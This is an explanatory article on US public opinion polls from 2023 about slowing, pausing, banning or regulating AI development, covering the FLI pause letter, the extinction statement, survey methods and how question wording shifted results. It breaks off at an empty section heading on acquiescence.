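# Public support in 2023 for slowing AI and holding AI companies accountable: the polls and the political debate

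## How the pace of AI became a public question in 2023

In 2023 pollsters in the United States asked the public far more often than before how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI), who should hold those companies to account, and whether anyone should build AI smarter than people. Pollsters had asked some of these questions in earlier years. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue by the research group AI Impacts, lists a 2017 survey by the polling firm Morning Consult on national and international regulation of AI, and a 2018 survey in which the research centre GovAI asked whether people supported developing machines that would outdo the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Several of the 2023 questions came from two public appeals that year, one in March for a six-month pause and one in May about the risk of human extinction. According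 to *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), AI Impacts' digest of that year's surveys, most Americans preferred slowing AI to speeding it up, and most supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban. Congress and the White House also took up the subject that year.

### The pause letter

The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Users type a question, and a large language model (a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word) writes the reply. OpenAI treated the launch as a test. According to an account that Willison (2023) reproduces, some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The company's president announced a million users within five days. Capital Brief's *From accident to US$86 billion startup* put the later figure at 100 million active users.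 Rival companies hurried out chatbots, and in March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from new technology, replied with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March, but most people first saw it about a week later. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also made demands that had no six-month limit: new regulators, tracking of very large computing resources, watermarks on AI-made material,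 an auditing system, and liability for harm that AI causes.

Readers noticed that the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" did not specify how to measure a model's power. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation needed to train a model as a stand-in, so that a pause would apply above some threshold. It also conceded that the wider list of reforms would take longer than six months.

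The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the main prize in computer science); Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. By 5 May the institute counted 27,565 signatures. A copy had leaked before publication, and somebody had added false names to the early list. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

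The largest companies made no such promise. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit to a pause, as Mollman (2023) reported, and OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, opposed the pause outright in an online debate that VentureBeat covered in April. LeCun favoured regulating products that reach the public, but he thought that halting research would hold back knowledge that could make the systems safer.

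Other critics disliked the letter even though they wanted more control over the companies. FLI had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The researchers who wrote it replied in a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023) that talk of "powerful digital minds" hid how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the world with synthetic media and gathering power. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products put out. They agreed with FLI on watermarking.

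AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* also argued that containment was impractical. It works for nuclear weapons because they are expensive and few people know how to build them, but a language model in the class of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI system, could already run on a 2020 laptop. This is a good argument against trying to contain language models in general, but a weaker one against FLI's proposal, which covered only the largest training runs by a handful of developers. The underlying disagreement is about where the danger lies. If it comes from thousands of applications that use existing models, as the critics thought, a pause in frontier training would not address it.

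Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for many years, refused to sign the letter for the opposite reason. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the letter asked for too little and that he wanted to "shut it all down".

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". More than 350 people had signed at release, according to Goudarzi (2023), and this time they included the heads of the leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Musk, Wozniak and Meta's leadership did not.

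Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained that the statement was deliberately short because a longer text can bury its message and give people small details to object to. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, argued less charitably that the vagueness let the companies' leaders sign without limiting anything they might want to do later. The statement doesn't mention a pause, a regulator or a date, so a poll respondent who agrees with it has endorsed a priority but not a specific policy.

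The campaign used polls from the first day. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reported that 61 percent of Americans believe AI threatens humanity's future. The figure evidently came from a mid-May Reuters/Ipsos survey, but Ipsos had described a weaker belief, that uncontrollable effects of AI *could* be harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk.

Critics renewed the objection about present harms more sharply. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that people misusing AI would do serious damage long before any system acted on its own, and that the regulations industry leaders were proposing would entrench their own firms. It added that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should close their data centres at once. Nature's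 editors argued in June that doomsday talk encourages nations to race and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed harms including wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that Nature's editors had left out the consequences of being wrong about extinction. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that society could work on both kinds of harm together, and FLI had written much the same in March. The disagreement depends largely on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, an empirical question that people in these exchanges answered by assertion far more than by measurement. Lazar and colleagues also asked whether a democratic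 majority anywhere supports creating such systems at all, a question that pollsters could put to the public directly.

### Slowdown, pause, ban and accountability

These appeals and replies contain four different proposals, and the polls asked about all of them.

A slowdown is a lower overall pace of AI development, with no set date or means of enforcement. A pause is a temporary halt to some development, usually for the six months proposed in the FLI letter. A ban prohibits anyone from building a certain kind of AI. Accountability means making AI companies answer to an outside regulator, licensing body, auditor or court.

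People confused the proposals immediately. Fortune (2023) reported FLI's pause letter on 29 March with a six-month "ban" in the headline and a "moratorium" in the article, while FLI was insisting that it wanted neither a pause nor a ban on AI research as a whole. (It did ask for a ban in a 2025 statement against superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans across most mental tasks.) The letter's critics accepted some proposals without accepting others. The Stochastic Parrots authors wanted accountability and thought the letter was a distraction, while LeCun accepted rules for products but rejected any delay to research.

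The public also distinguished between slowing AI and regulating it. AI Impacts' catalogue of surveys includes one of 2,052 people by Public First, a British policy and research consultancy, dated 19 March 2023, before the letter became public. In it, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 11% wanted to accelerate it and 39% preferred to continue at around the same pace. Only 24% thought a ban on new AI research was a good idea, while 48% thought it was a bad one. But 50% liked the idea of a new regulator for AI models similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. If everyone answered both questions, at least 17% of the sample liked the idea of the regulator but did not say they wanted to slow AI development.

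Some survey questions combine two proposals. One 2023 survey asked whether it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". We can't tell from a "yes" whether the respondent favored stopping AI progress or slowing it.

### How a poll is made

Pollsters cannot interview all 260 million adults, so they survey a sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being invited, for instance because the pollster draws telephone numbers or home addresses at random. Quinnipiac University, Monmouth University and Fox News all polled by telephone on AI in 2023. Other pollsters choose their sample from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys online, often for small rewards. YouGov, which produced many of the year's figures, uses an opt-in panel. The Pew Research Center also interviews people online, but its panel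 is a probability sample because it recruits from randomly drawn addresses.

No sample matches the country exactly, so pollsters correct for the differences by weighting the responses. Suppose that people over 65 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of a sample. Each of their responses then counts as two, and each of the others counts as 0.89 (0.8 divided by 0.9). If 70% of the older group and 50% of the rest favour a slowdown, the raw result is 52% and the weighted result is 54%. Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster knows and uses, such as age, sex, education or past vote. People who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which would matter in a poll about AI, and ordinary weights would not remove that difference.

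The margin of error describes how far a result may stray through the luck of the draw alone. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0158 and the margin is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. If a pollster repeated the survey a hundred times, about 95 of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure. The margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 58% in April to 61% in June may not reflect a real change in opinion. Uneven weights widen the margin further. Opt-in pollsters often publish a margin too, but it assumes that weighting has made the panel behave like a random sample.

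The margin of error does not account for a question's wording. On 3 April YouGov asked 20,810 people about a six-month pause in AI development, a sample large enough to give a margin of 0.7 points. Support was 69%, but the respondents had first read a message in favour of a pause. About a week later, with a modified question and 1,000 respondents, support was 58%. Reason magazine's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* repeated the "almost 70 percent" without mentioning the message. This is why it is important to check a poll's topline, the document that gives the exact questions and overall percentages. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of the field, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

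### Who paid for the questions

By September 2023, AI Impacts knew of about 28 surveys of the American public from that year that it considered high-quality. Its January 2024 catalogue lists 45 surveys, but some date from well before 2023.

News organisations, universities and polling firms ran many of the polls: Reuters with Ipsos, Axios with Morning Consult, Fox News, Quinnipiac, Monmouth, and YouGov on its own behalf. Others came from organisations with a stake in policy. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), founded in 2023, is an advocacy group that commissions polls and argues for caution on AI. AI Impacts says three others may have agendas: Public First; Data for Progress, a progressive American think tank; and Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit with roots in effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good, and it has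 long taken AI risk seriously. AI Impacts also warns that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may decide whether to release a survey based on its results.

A sponsor chooses the topics, wording and order of the questions, even when an independent firm does the interviewing, as YouGov did for AIPI. Three surveys that summer measured agreement with the extinction sentence. YouGov's own poll in June found 55%, Rethink Priorities found 59%, and AIPI's poll in July found 70%. The 15-point gap between the two polls YouGov conducted is about four times what chance would explain in random samples of their size. AIPI surveyed voters rather than all adults, and did so some weeks later, so its influence as sponsor is hard to isolate.

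## Polls that asked whether AI should slow down or pause

Between 33% and 72% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down in 2023, depending on the poll. Pollsters offered different answer choices and used stronger or weaker wording, and some told respondents about ChatGPT or the pause letter before asking. Wherever people could choose between slower and faster development, far more chose slower.

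### The main polls

Public First did its interviews from 8 to 19 March, just before the pause letter appeared. The same month, Data for Progress polled likely voters about slowing AI at some cost to the economy (Kacholia, *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI*). On 3 April YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause. The June survey in YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) included the same question without mentioning the letter. Between those two surveys, the polling firm Change Research interviewed voters for Future Majority, a political strategy group. Riddle (2023) published the findings in *Voter Opinion on AI's Impact on the Future of Work*.

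*Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, a press release from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), announced the results of the poll that YouGov carried out for AIPI in July. The release covers only some of the poll's questions, so the AIPI figures below come from AI Impacts' catalogue of surveys. The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI systems, asked about the pace of AI development in its 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality and Sentience (AIMS).

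| Sponsor | Dates in 2023 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 8–19 March | 2,052 adults | Accelerate AI development, continue at around the same pace, or slow it? | 11% accelerate, 39% same pace, 33% slow, 16% don't know |
| Data for Progress | March | 1,194 likely voters | Slow AI progress even at a cost to short-term growth and competitiveness? | 56% for slowing, 35% for the opposing statement |
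| YouGov | 3 April | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a sentence about the open letter | 69% support, 13% oppose, 18% not sure |
| Future Majority | 6–9 May | 2,461 voters in competitive congressional districts | Pause the rollout of software like ChatGPT so that the government can study its impact? | 71% support, 19% oppose, 10% not sure |
| YouGov | 1–5 June | 2,000 adult citizens | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 56% support, 20% oppose, 23% not sure |
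| AIPI | 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | Slow down the development and deployment of AI, or develop and deploy it more quickly? | 72% slow down, 12% more quickly |
| AIPI | 18–21 July | same poll | "Go slowly and deliberately" or "speed up development", after brief arguments | 82% slowly, 8% speed up |
| AIPI | 18–21 July | same poll | Would it be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed"? | 62% agree, 26% disagree |
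| AIPI | 18–21 July | same poll | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% support, 25% oppose |
| YouGov | August | 1,000 citizens | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58% support, 19% oppose |
| Sentience Institute (AIMS) | 2023 | US adults | Is the pace of AI development too fast, fine or too slow? | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 2.5% too slow, 19% not sure |

The evidence on whether people wanted AI to slow down relies heavily on online polls, including those by Public First, Data for Progress and YouGov. AI Impacts lists telephone polls from 2023 that asked about worry, benefits and regulation, but none that asked whether development should slow down. If online panels attract people who are comfortable with technology, these polls would tend to understate support for a slowdown. Nobody has shown how large that effect was in 2023.

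### Why "slow down" ranges from 33% to 72%

Public First asked respondents whether we should accelerate AI development, continue "around the same pace as we do now", or slow down. Each option began with a reminder of AI's potential risks and benefits. Continuing at the same pace was the most popular choice. AI Impacts records only two statements for AIPI's question, one for slowing AI down and one for developing and deploying it more quickly, so voters who were content with the present pace had to choose one of these or decline to answer.

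If everyone who chose "around the same pace" in Public First's survey had chosen slowing instead, the result would have been 72% for slowing, 11% for acceleration and 16% unsure. AIPI got 72% and 12%, with 16% taking neither side. This match is partly luck, because AIPI interviewed voters rather than all adults, and four months later, after GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement had all been in the news. But it means AIPI's lack of a middle option could account for the whole gap between the two polls.

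One way to compare polls with and without a middle option is to drop everyone who chose it, along with everyone who was unsure, and calculate the cautious share of those who are left:

cautious share = slower ÷ (slower + faster).

For Public First, this is 33 ÷ 44, or 75%. The table also gives a second calculation, which includes people who chose a middle answer and excludes only those with no opinion.

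| Poll | Slower | Same pace or fine | Faster | Slower, as a share of those who chose a side | Slower, as a share of everyone with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 33% | 39% | 11% | 75% | 40% |
| AIPI | 72% | none recorded | 12% | 86% | 86% |
| AIMS | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 95% | 60% |

In all three polls, at least three in four people who chose a side wanted slower development. Counting only these people narrows the gap between the highest and lowest results from 39 percentage points to 20. AIMS has the highest share mainly because so few people thought AI was developing too slowly. If 5% had said so instead of 2.5%, its share would have been 91%.

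The calculation leaves out more than half of Public First's sample, including people who wanted to continue at the same pace and so did not think AI should slow down. In March, 50% of Public First's respondents wanted the present pace or a faster one, and 33% wanted to slow down. In AIMS, 49% thought the pace too fast and 32.5% thought it fine or too slow. Few Americans in either poll wanted AI to go faster, but only in AIMS did those who wanted it to go slower outnumber those who wanted the present pace or a faster one.

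Some of that disagreement may reflect a real change in opinion between March and later in the year. Some may also come from the questions, since judging that AI is moving too fast now is different from proposing to slow it down.

AIPI's own poll is better evidence of how much wording matters, because the date and sample are the same for every question. Support for caution was 82% when the cautious answer was to "go slowly and deliberately", 72% when it was to slow down, and 62% when it was to agree that it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly. Few people object to being deliberate, and someone can want it without wanting any particular reduction in speed, while "stopped" is a much stronger word. The 20-point gap between these questions is about half the 39-point gap between Public First and AIPI.

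The AIMS results show a gap of similar size. Only 49% thought AI development was too fast, but 71% supported government regulation that would slow it, and 69% supported a six-month pause. Some of that support must have come from people who thought the pace was fine or weren't sure. They may have wanted a slowdown as a precaution, or they may have agreed because the proposed policies sounded reasonable.

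Data for Progress asked respondents to choose between a statement for slowing AI, even if the country gave up some short-term growth and international competitiveness, and a statement against slowing it. Slowing was the choice of 56% of respondents, or 62% of the 91% who picked a side. The second statement did not call for speeding AI up, so people who liked the current pace could choose it. The 62% is therefore more comparable to the last column of the table above, where Public First's figure from the same month is 40%.

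The Data for Progress figure was not the lower of the two, even though the poll mentioned economic costs. Its respondents had also read about what ChatGPT does and how it might affect various industries. According to Kacholia, 55% said they had heard "nothing at all" about ChatGPT, so a large part of the sample was giving an opinion about the speed of a technology whose best-known product they had learned of a few minutes earlier. Those opinions could still be sincere, but the information the pollster chose to give could easily have shaped them.

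### AIPI's headline figures

AIPI's press release reported the most widely quoted result of the year, that 72% of voters preferred slowing down AI development and "just 8%" preferred speeding it up. AI Impacts' record of the poll has no question with that result, but it lists 72% to 12% on one question and 82% to 8% on another. The press release seems to combine the 72% from one question with the 8% from the other.

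The error makes little difference to the overall finding. Voters who wanted to slow down outnumbered those who wanted to speed up by six to one on the first question and ten to one on the second, while the published pair implies nine to one. But Vox repeated the error, reporting that "a whopping 72 percent" wanted to slow down and 8% wanted to speed up. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* gave 82% and 8%, which matches AI Impacts' record of the second question, but did not mention that respondents had first read brief arguments. The two articles therefore gave different majorities for what looked like the same question.

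The press release also gives two different figures for the share of voters who believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, 83% in the opening paragraph and 86% in the list of findings. AI Impacts' breakdown supports the higher figure, since 28% thought such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, which adds up to 86%. No combination of the answers gives 83%. Without the people who thought a catastrophe only somewhat likely, the figure is 53%.

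Neither slip is evidence that AIPI tampered with the poll, and YouGov did the interviewing. But AIPI was open about wanting to use the results. In its press release, it complained that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and promised to fill that role. It also said part of its mission was to press lawmakers to act. These aims are another reason to cite the topline results rather than the announcement.

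The sample looks ordinary for a poll of voters. According to Vox, 47% of respondents aligned themselves with Joe Biden and 42% with Donald Trump, 73% were white, and most had no college degree. Vox contrasted the result with the views of Sam Altman and of Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had argued that the United States could not afford to slow down while China raced ahead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the results appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". The poll measured only popular opinion, however, and the signatures on the pause letter showed that the elite disagreed among themselves.

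### From a slowdown to a pause

A pause, which is a more definite proposal than a slowdown, was also very popular in YouGov's large poll of 3 April. 41% supported it strongly and 28% somewhat, while 9% opposed it somewhat and 4% strongly. Before answering, respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". *New survey*, a post about the poll on the discussion forum LessWrong, warned that this introduction may have influenced the answers. Respondents read nothing about the experts who opposed a pause, such as LeCun and Ng, or about its possible downsides.

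In June YouGov asked the same question without the introduction. Support was 13 points lower, at 56%. Almost all of the difference was in strong support, which was 30% instead of 41%. Opposition was 7 points higher and uncertainty 5. The missing introduction probably explains most of the difference in support, because YouGov had already found 58% support with a modified question about a week after the first poll. It may not explain all of it, because the June poll was taken two months after the first and left out non-citizens.

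The result in August was 58% again, made up of 36% who supported a pause strongly and 22% who supported it somewhat. (The summary of surveys that AI Impacts published in September gives strong support alone as 58%, apparently by putting the total in the wrong place.)

In these questions, YouGov didn't specify what "some kinds of AI development" meant, who would impose the pause, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. FLI had in mind training runs larger than GPT-4, but respondents might just as well have thought of military robots or programs that make fake videos. A majority in favor therefore shows support for the general idea of a temporary halt, on terms that respondents may have imagined differently.

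Future Majority's question differed by asking about a pause in the rollout of software like ChatGPT rather than its development, which is closer to LeCun's preference for regulating products than to FLI's proposal. It also set no time limit and gave a reason for the pause, which was that the government could use it to study the effects on jobs and national security. Support was 71%, and 45% supported the idea strongly, the highest share for any of the pause questions. But the sample can't represent the whole country because it came only from competitive congressional districts, meaning those that Republicans had won narrowly in 2022 or had won in 2022 after Biden carried them in 2020.

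### What happens when the measure gets harder

AIPI also asked about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", which 49% supported and 25% opposed. Support was 23 points lower than for slowing down in the same poll. The institute's second press release, *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*, reported this support as "about half of voters" and listed it fifth of six findings.

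About a quarter of AIPI's voters took neither side on the legal pause, compared with a tenth of the voters in Future Majority's poll. This explains only part of why AIPI's figure is lower. Among those who took a side, 86% preferred slowing down to speeding up, but only 66% supported the legal pause. Some people who would like AI to slow down evidently don't want the government to force companies to stop. The pause letter's signatories wanted a government moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause voluntarily. A legal pause had twice as many supporters as opponents, but it did not have a clear majority.

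A ban on new AI research was unpopular. Public First asked people to rate several possible government policies from 1 (a very bad idea) to 7 (a very good idea). For "banning new research into AI", 24% chose 5, 6 or 7, while 48% chose 1, 2 or 3. Another 16% chose the midpoint and 13% didn't know. The most common answer was 1, which 24% chose, while only 10% chose 7.

Support was lower for stricter measures, at 72% for slowing down, 49% for a legally enforced pause and 24% for a ban on new research. The first two figures come from the same poll, so the difference between them is fairly reliable. The third comes from a Public First poll in a different season, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of the people who wanted a slowdown rejected a ban. Public First's own figures for a slowdown and a ban are closer, at 33% and 24%. Opposition shows more clearly how its respondents felt about a ban, since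 only 11% wanted to accelerate AI but 48% thought banning new research was a bad idea.

The ban was also worded very broadly. It would have covered university work on medical imaging as well as new large language models, and hardly any campaigners in 2023 were asking for that. The 24% therefore measures support for a position well beyond the pause letter, and it is weak evidence of support for narrower bans, such as a ban on AI that would surpass people.

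Later polls found more support for pauses with a condition attached. In a Future of Life Institute survey, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In a September 2026 Data for Progress poll, reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds backed a pause combined with a ban on superintelligence.

### Differences by sex, age and party

In 2023, Republicans were more inclined than Democrats to support slowing AI, and women more than men. The differences were modest and disappeared on the question of a ban.

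| Group | Slow AI development (Public First, March) | Support a six-month pause (YouGov, June) | Oppose the pause (YouGov, June) | Ban on new AI research a good idea (Public First, March) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 31% | 53% | 27% | 23% |
| Women | 36% | 59% | 14% | 24% |
| Democrats | 29% | 53% | 24% | 25% |
| Independents | 33% | 54% | 20% | 23% |
| Republicans | 43% | 63% | 18% | 25% |

Results for subgroups have wider margins of error because they rest on fewer people. In YouGov's June poll, 521 Republicans and 701 Democrats answered the pause question. Allowing for the weighting, chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points between them, but the actual gap was 10 points. The gap was wider by 2020 vote, with 70% of Trump voters supporting the pause compared with 57% of Biden voters.

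Other polls show the same pattern, though less strongly. In the Data for Progress survey, 58% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats preferred to slow AI down. In Future Majority's poll, 73% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats supported pausing the rollout. AIPI reported that Republicans favoured a legally mandated pause by two to one. None of these gaps resembles the usual partisan divide. In all three polls that offered no middle option and published results by party, majorities of both parties favoured a pause or slowdown.

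That picture also changes when people can choose the present pace. In Public First's survey, which offered that option, 44% of Democrats chose it and 29% chose slowing, while 43% of Republicans chose slowing and 36% chose the present pace. Only 13% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans chose to accelerate AI. The same survey could thus support a headline that Republicans want to slow AI and Democrats don't, or one that neither party wants to accelerate it.

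Men and women differed more in opposition than in support. In June, men were almost twice as likely as women to oppose a pause (27% against 14%), while women were more often unsure. Public First found a similar pattern in March, when 45% of men and 34% of women wanted to continue at the same pace, and 12% of men and 20% of women said they didn't know.

Support for a pause rose with age in YouGov's June poll, from 47% among people under 30 to 61% among those aged 65 and over. Strong support rose more steeply, from 17% to 39%. *New survey* found no clear effect of age in the April poll, at least when strong and moderate support were combined. In Public First's survey, older groups were only slightly more likely to support slowing down but much less likely to support acceleration, which 20% of those aged 35 to 44 supported, compared with 6% of those aged 55 and over. AI Impacts saw a similar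 pattern across the year's surveys, where young people, men, the college-educated and Democrats tended to be more optimistic about AI.

The age pattern reverses for a ban. Only 13% of Public First's respondents aged 65 and over thought that banning new AI research was a good idea, compared with 33% of those aged 25 to 34. This is weak evidence that younger respondents particularly wanted a ban, because they seem to have rated almost any policy on the list more highly. The 25-to-34 group was also much more likely than the oldest group to favour more government funding for AI research (42% against 25%), a new tax on AI models (45% against 18%) and more use of AI in the school curriculum (46% against 19%).

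## Whether the majorities survive other wordings and opposing arguments

Many Americans had probably never considered slowing AI until a pollster asked them. More than half of the voters in the Data for Progress poll, for example, had heard nothing about ChatGPT. One objection to the year's polls is that the majorities don't reflect real opinions, because people with no settled view looked for a hint in the question and answered accordingly. Survey researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions. Rethink Priorities acknowledged in its report on an April 2023 survey that it still had work to do to ensure its own questions about AI did not produce them.

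Pollsters can test the objection that people take their answers from the question by changing its wording. If the objection is right, support for a pause should fall sharply when the question no longer mentions worried experts, or when it also mentions experts who disagree with them.

### YouGov's three versions of the pause question

YouGov ran such a test on 7–11 April, after readers and journalists commented on its large poll of 3 April. It surveyed 1,000 adult citizens and randomly assigned each to one of three versions of the question. The plain version asked only whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". The pro-pause version repeated the introduction from 3 April, about the technology leaders' letter and its warning of "profound risks". The balanced version added that critics said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research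 that could bring enormous social and economic benefits.

| Version | Date in 2023 | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-pause | 3 April | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| Plain | 7–11 April | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Pro-pause | 7–11 April | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| Balanced | 7–11 April | 60% | 20% | 75% |

(The 58% that AI Impacts lists for the second poll seems to be the plain version, which YouGov's article puts at 57%.)

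Because chance decided who read which version, the wording was the only systematic difference between the three April groups. YouGov concluded that it seemed to have "little effect". But each version went to only about 333 people, which limits how small an effect the experiment could detect. The 95% margin for the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂).

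With support near 60% in both groups, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points. Support was 4 points higher with the pro-pause introduction, so the introduction's true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 11.5. Uneven survey weights widen that range. If they increased the variance by half, the margin would be about 9 points.

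An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. With 333 people in each group, YouGov's experiment had about an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result if the true effect was 11 points, but less than a 20% chance if it was 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect, YouGov would have needed about 2,350 people in each group, seven times as many as it had.

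The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect of wording but not a moderate one. The majority did not depend on telling people that experts wanted a pause, since 57% of those who read the plain version supported one, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Adding the critics' case to the pro-pause introduction made no detectable difference, with support at 60% compared with 61% without it.

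The plain version was less neutral than it looks, however, because in this poll YouGov asked about the pause after a series of questions on human extinction, including whether AI might cause it. Every group had answered those questions, so the comparison between versions is still fair. But we can't infer from the 57% how people would answer if they hadn't just been asked about extinction. The earlier questions may also have weakened the effect of the introduction, since a sentence about profound risks adds little for people who have just considered nine ways humanity could die out.

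The pro-pause version drew 69% support on 3 April and 61% about a week later. This 8-point gap is twice the largest gap between versions in the experiment and is probably not due to chance alone, since the margin of error for this comparison is about 5 points before allowing for weights. The 3 April poll was taken soon after the letter, included non-citizens, and had a question about whether AI would overtake human intelligence before the one about the pause. Any of these differences could have affected the result, but the randomised experiment didn't test them.

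The experiment also weakens one explanation for the drop in support for a pause from 69% in April to 56% in June, which is that YouGov left out the introduction in June. Leaving it out lowered support by only 4 points in the experiment, so it would account for most of the 13-point drop only if its true effect was near the top of the range consistent with the experiment. The decline in publicity after the first wave may have mattered as much.

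YouGov's results for people who often used AI tools also count against the idea that support came from ignorance. On all three versions of the question, these people were at least as likely as the public overall to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure, so familiarity with the technology seems to have led people to form opinions both for and against a pause.

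### A replication with both sides stated

Elsey and Moss ran a similar test for Rethink Priorities the same month and reported it in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023). They recruited 2,523 American adults through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, and kept the 2,444 who consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks. Respondents read that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter and that others took a different view.

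Support for a pause was 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. Compared with YouGov's balanced version, support was 9 points lower, opposition was 5 points higher, and the share taking neither side was 4 points higher. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one. Their majority is less certain, because a simple random sample of this size has a margin of error of about 2 points.

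Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower support. That is plausible, since telling respondents how many people signed can nudge them toward agreeing. But its sample and estimation method also differed from YouGov's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

The method was multilevel regression and poststratification, which pollsters often use to draw conclusions about a population from an unrepresentative sample. In the first of its two steps, a statistical model estimates how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. Some combinations of these traits hardly appear in the sample. If only four retired Republican men in Wyoming took part and all four wanted a pause, raw support among such men would be 100%. The model moves that figure towards the results for similar people, and moves it further when the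 group is smaller.

The second step multiplies the estimate for each group by that group's share of the population and adds up the results:

national estimate = sum of (group's share of the population × estimated support in the group).

Suppose there were only two groups, one with 30% of adults and 60% support, and the other with 70% of adults and 47% support. The national estimate would be 0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 47, or 51%, however many people from each group answered.

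Like ordinary weighting, the method corrects only for traits included in the model. Rethink Priorities checked one likely source of error by reweighting the data for how often people used the internet, and the results barely changed. Where infrequent users differed, they tended to be more concerned about AI. The survey couldn't reach people who never go online, about 7% of adults in 2021. But even if all of them opposed a pause, and the published figures described everyone else, supporters would still lead by 47% to 30%.

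The answers were also more consistent with each other than random guesses would be. People were more likely to support a pause if they expected more harm from AI, worried about it more, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. Those who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. This is moderate evidence that people were drawing on a general attitude to AI, although some may have tried to be consistent within one questionnaire.

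In YouGov's second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Rethink Priorities also found that older people were less likely to expect extinction, yet the oldest group appeared the most supportive of a pause, so fear of extinction can't be the main reason for that group's support. Older people may have had other reasons for caution, such as jobs or a general distrust of rapid change, but answers to a question about a pause don't show which.

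### Acquiescence and careless answers

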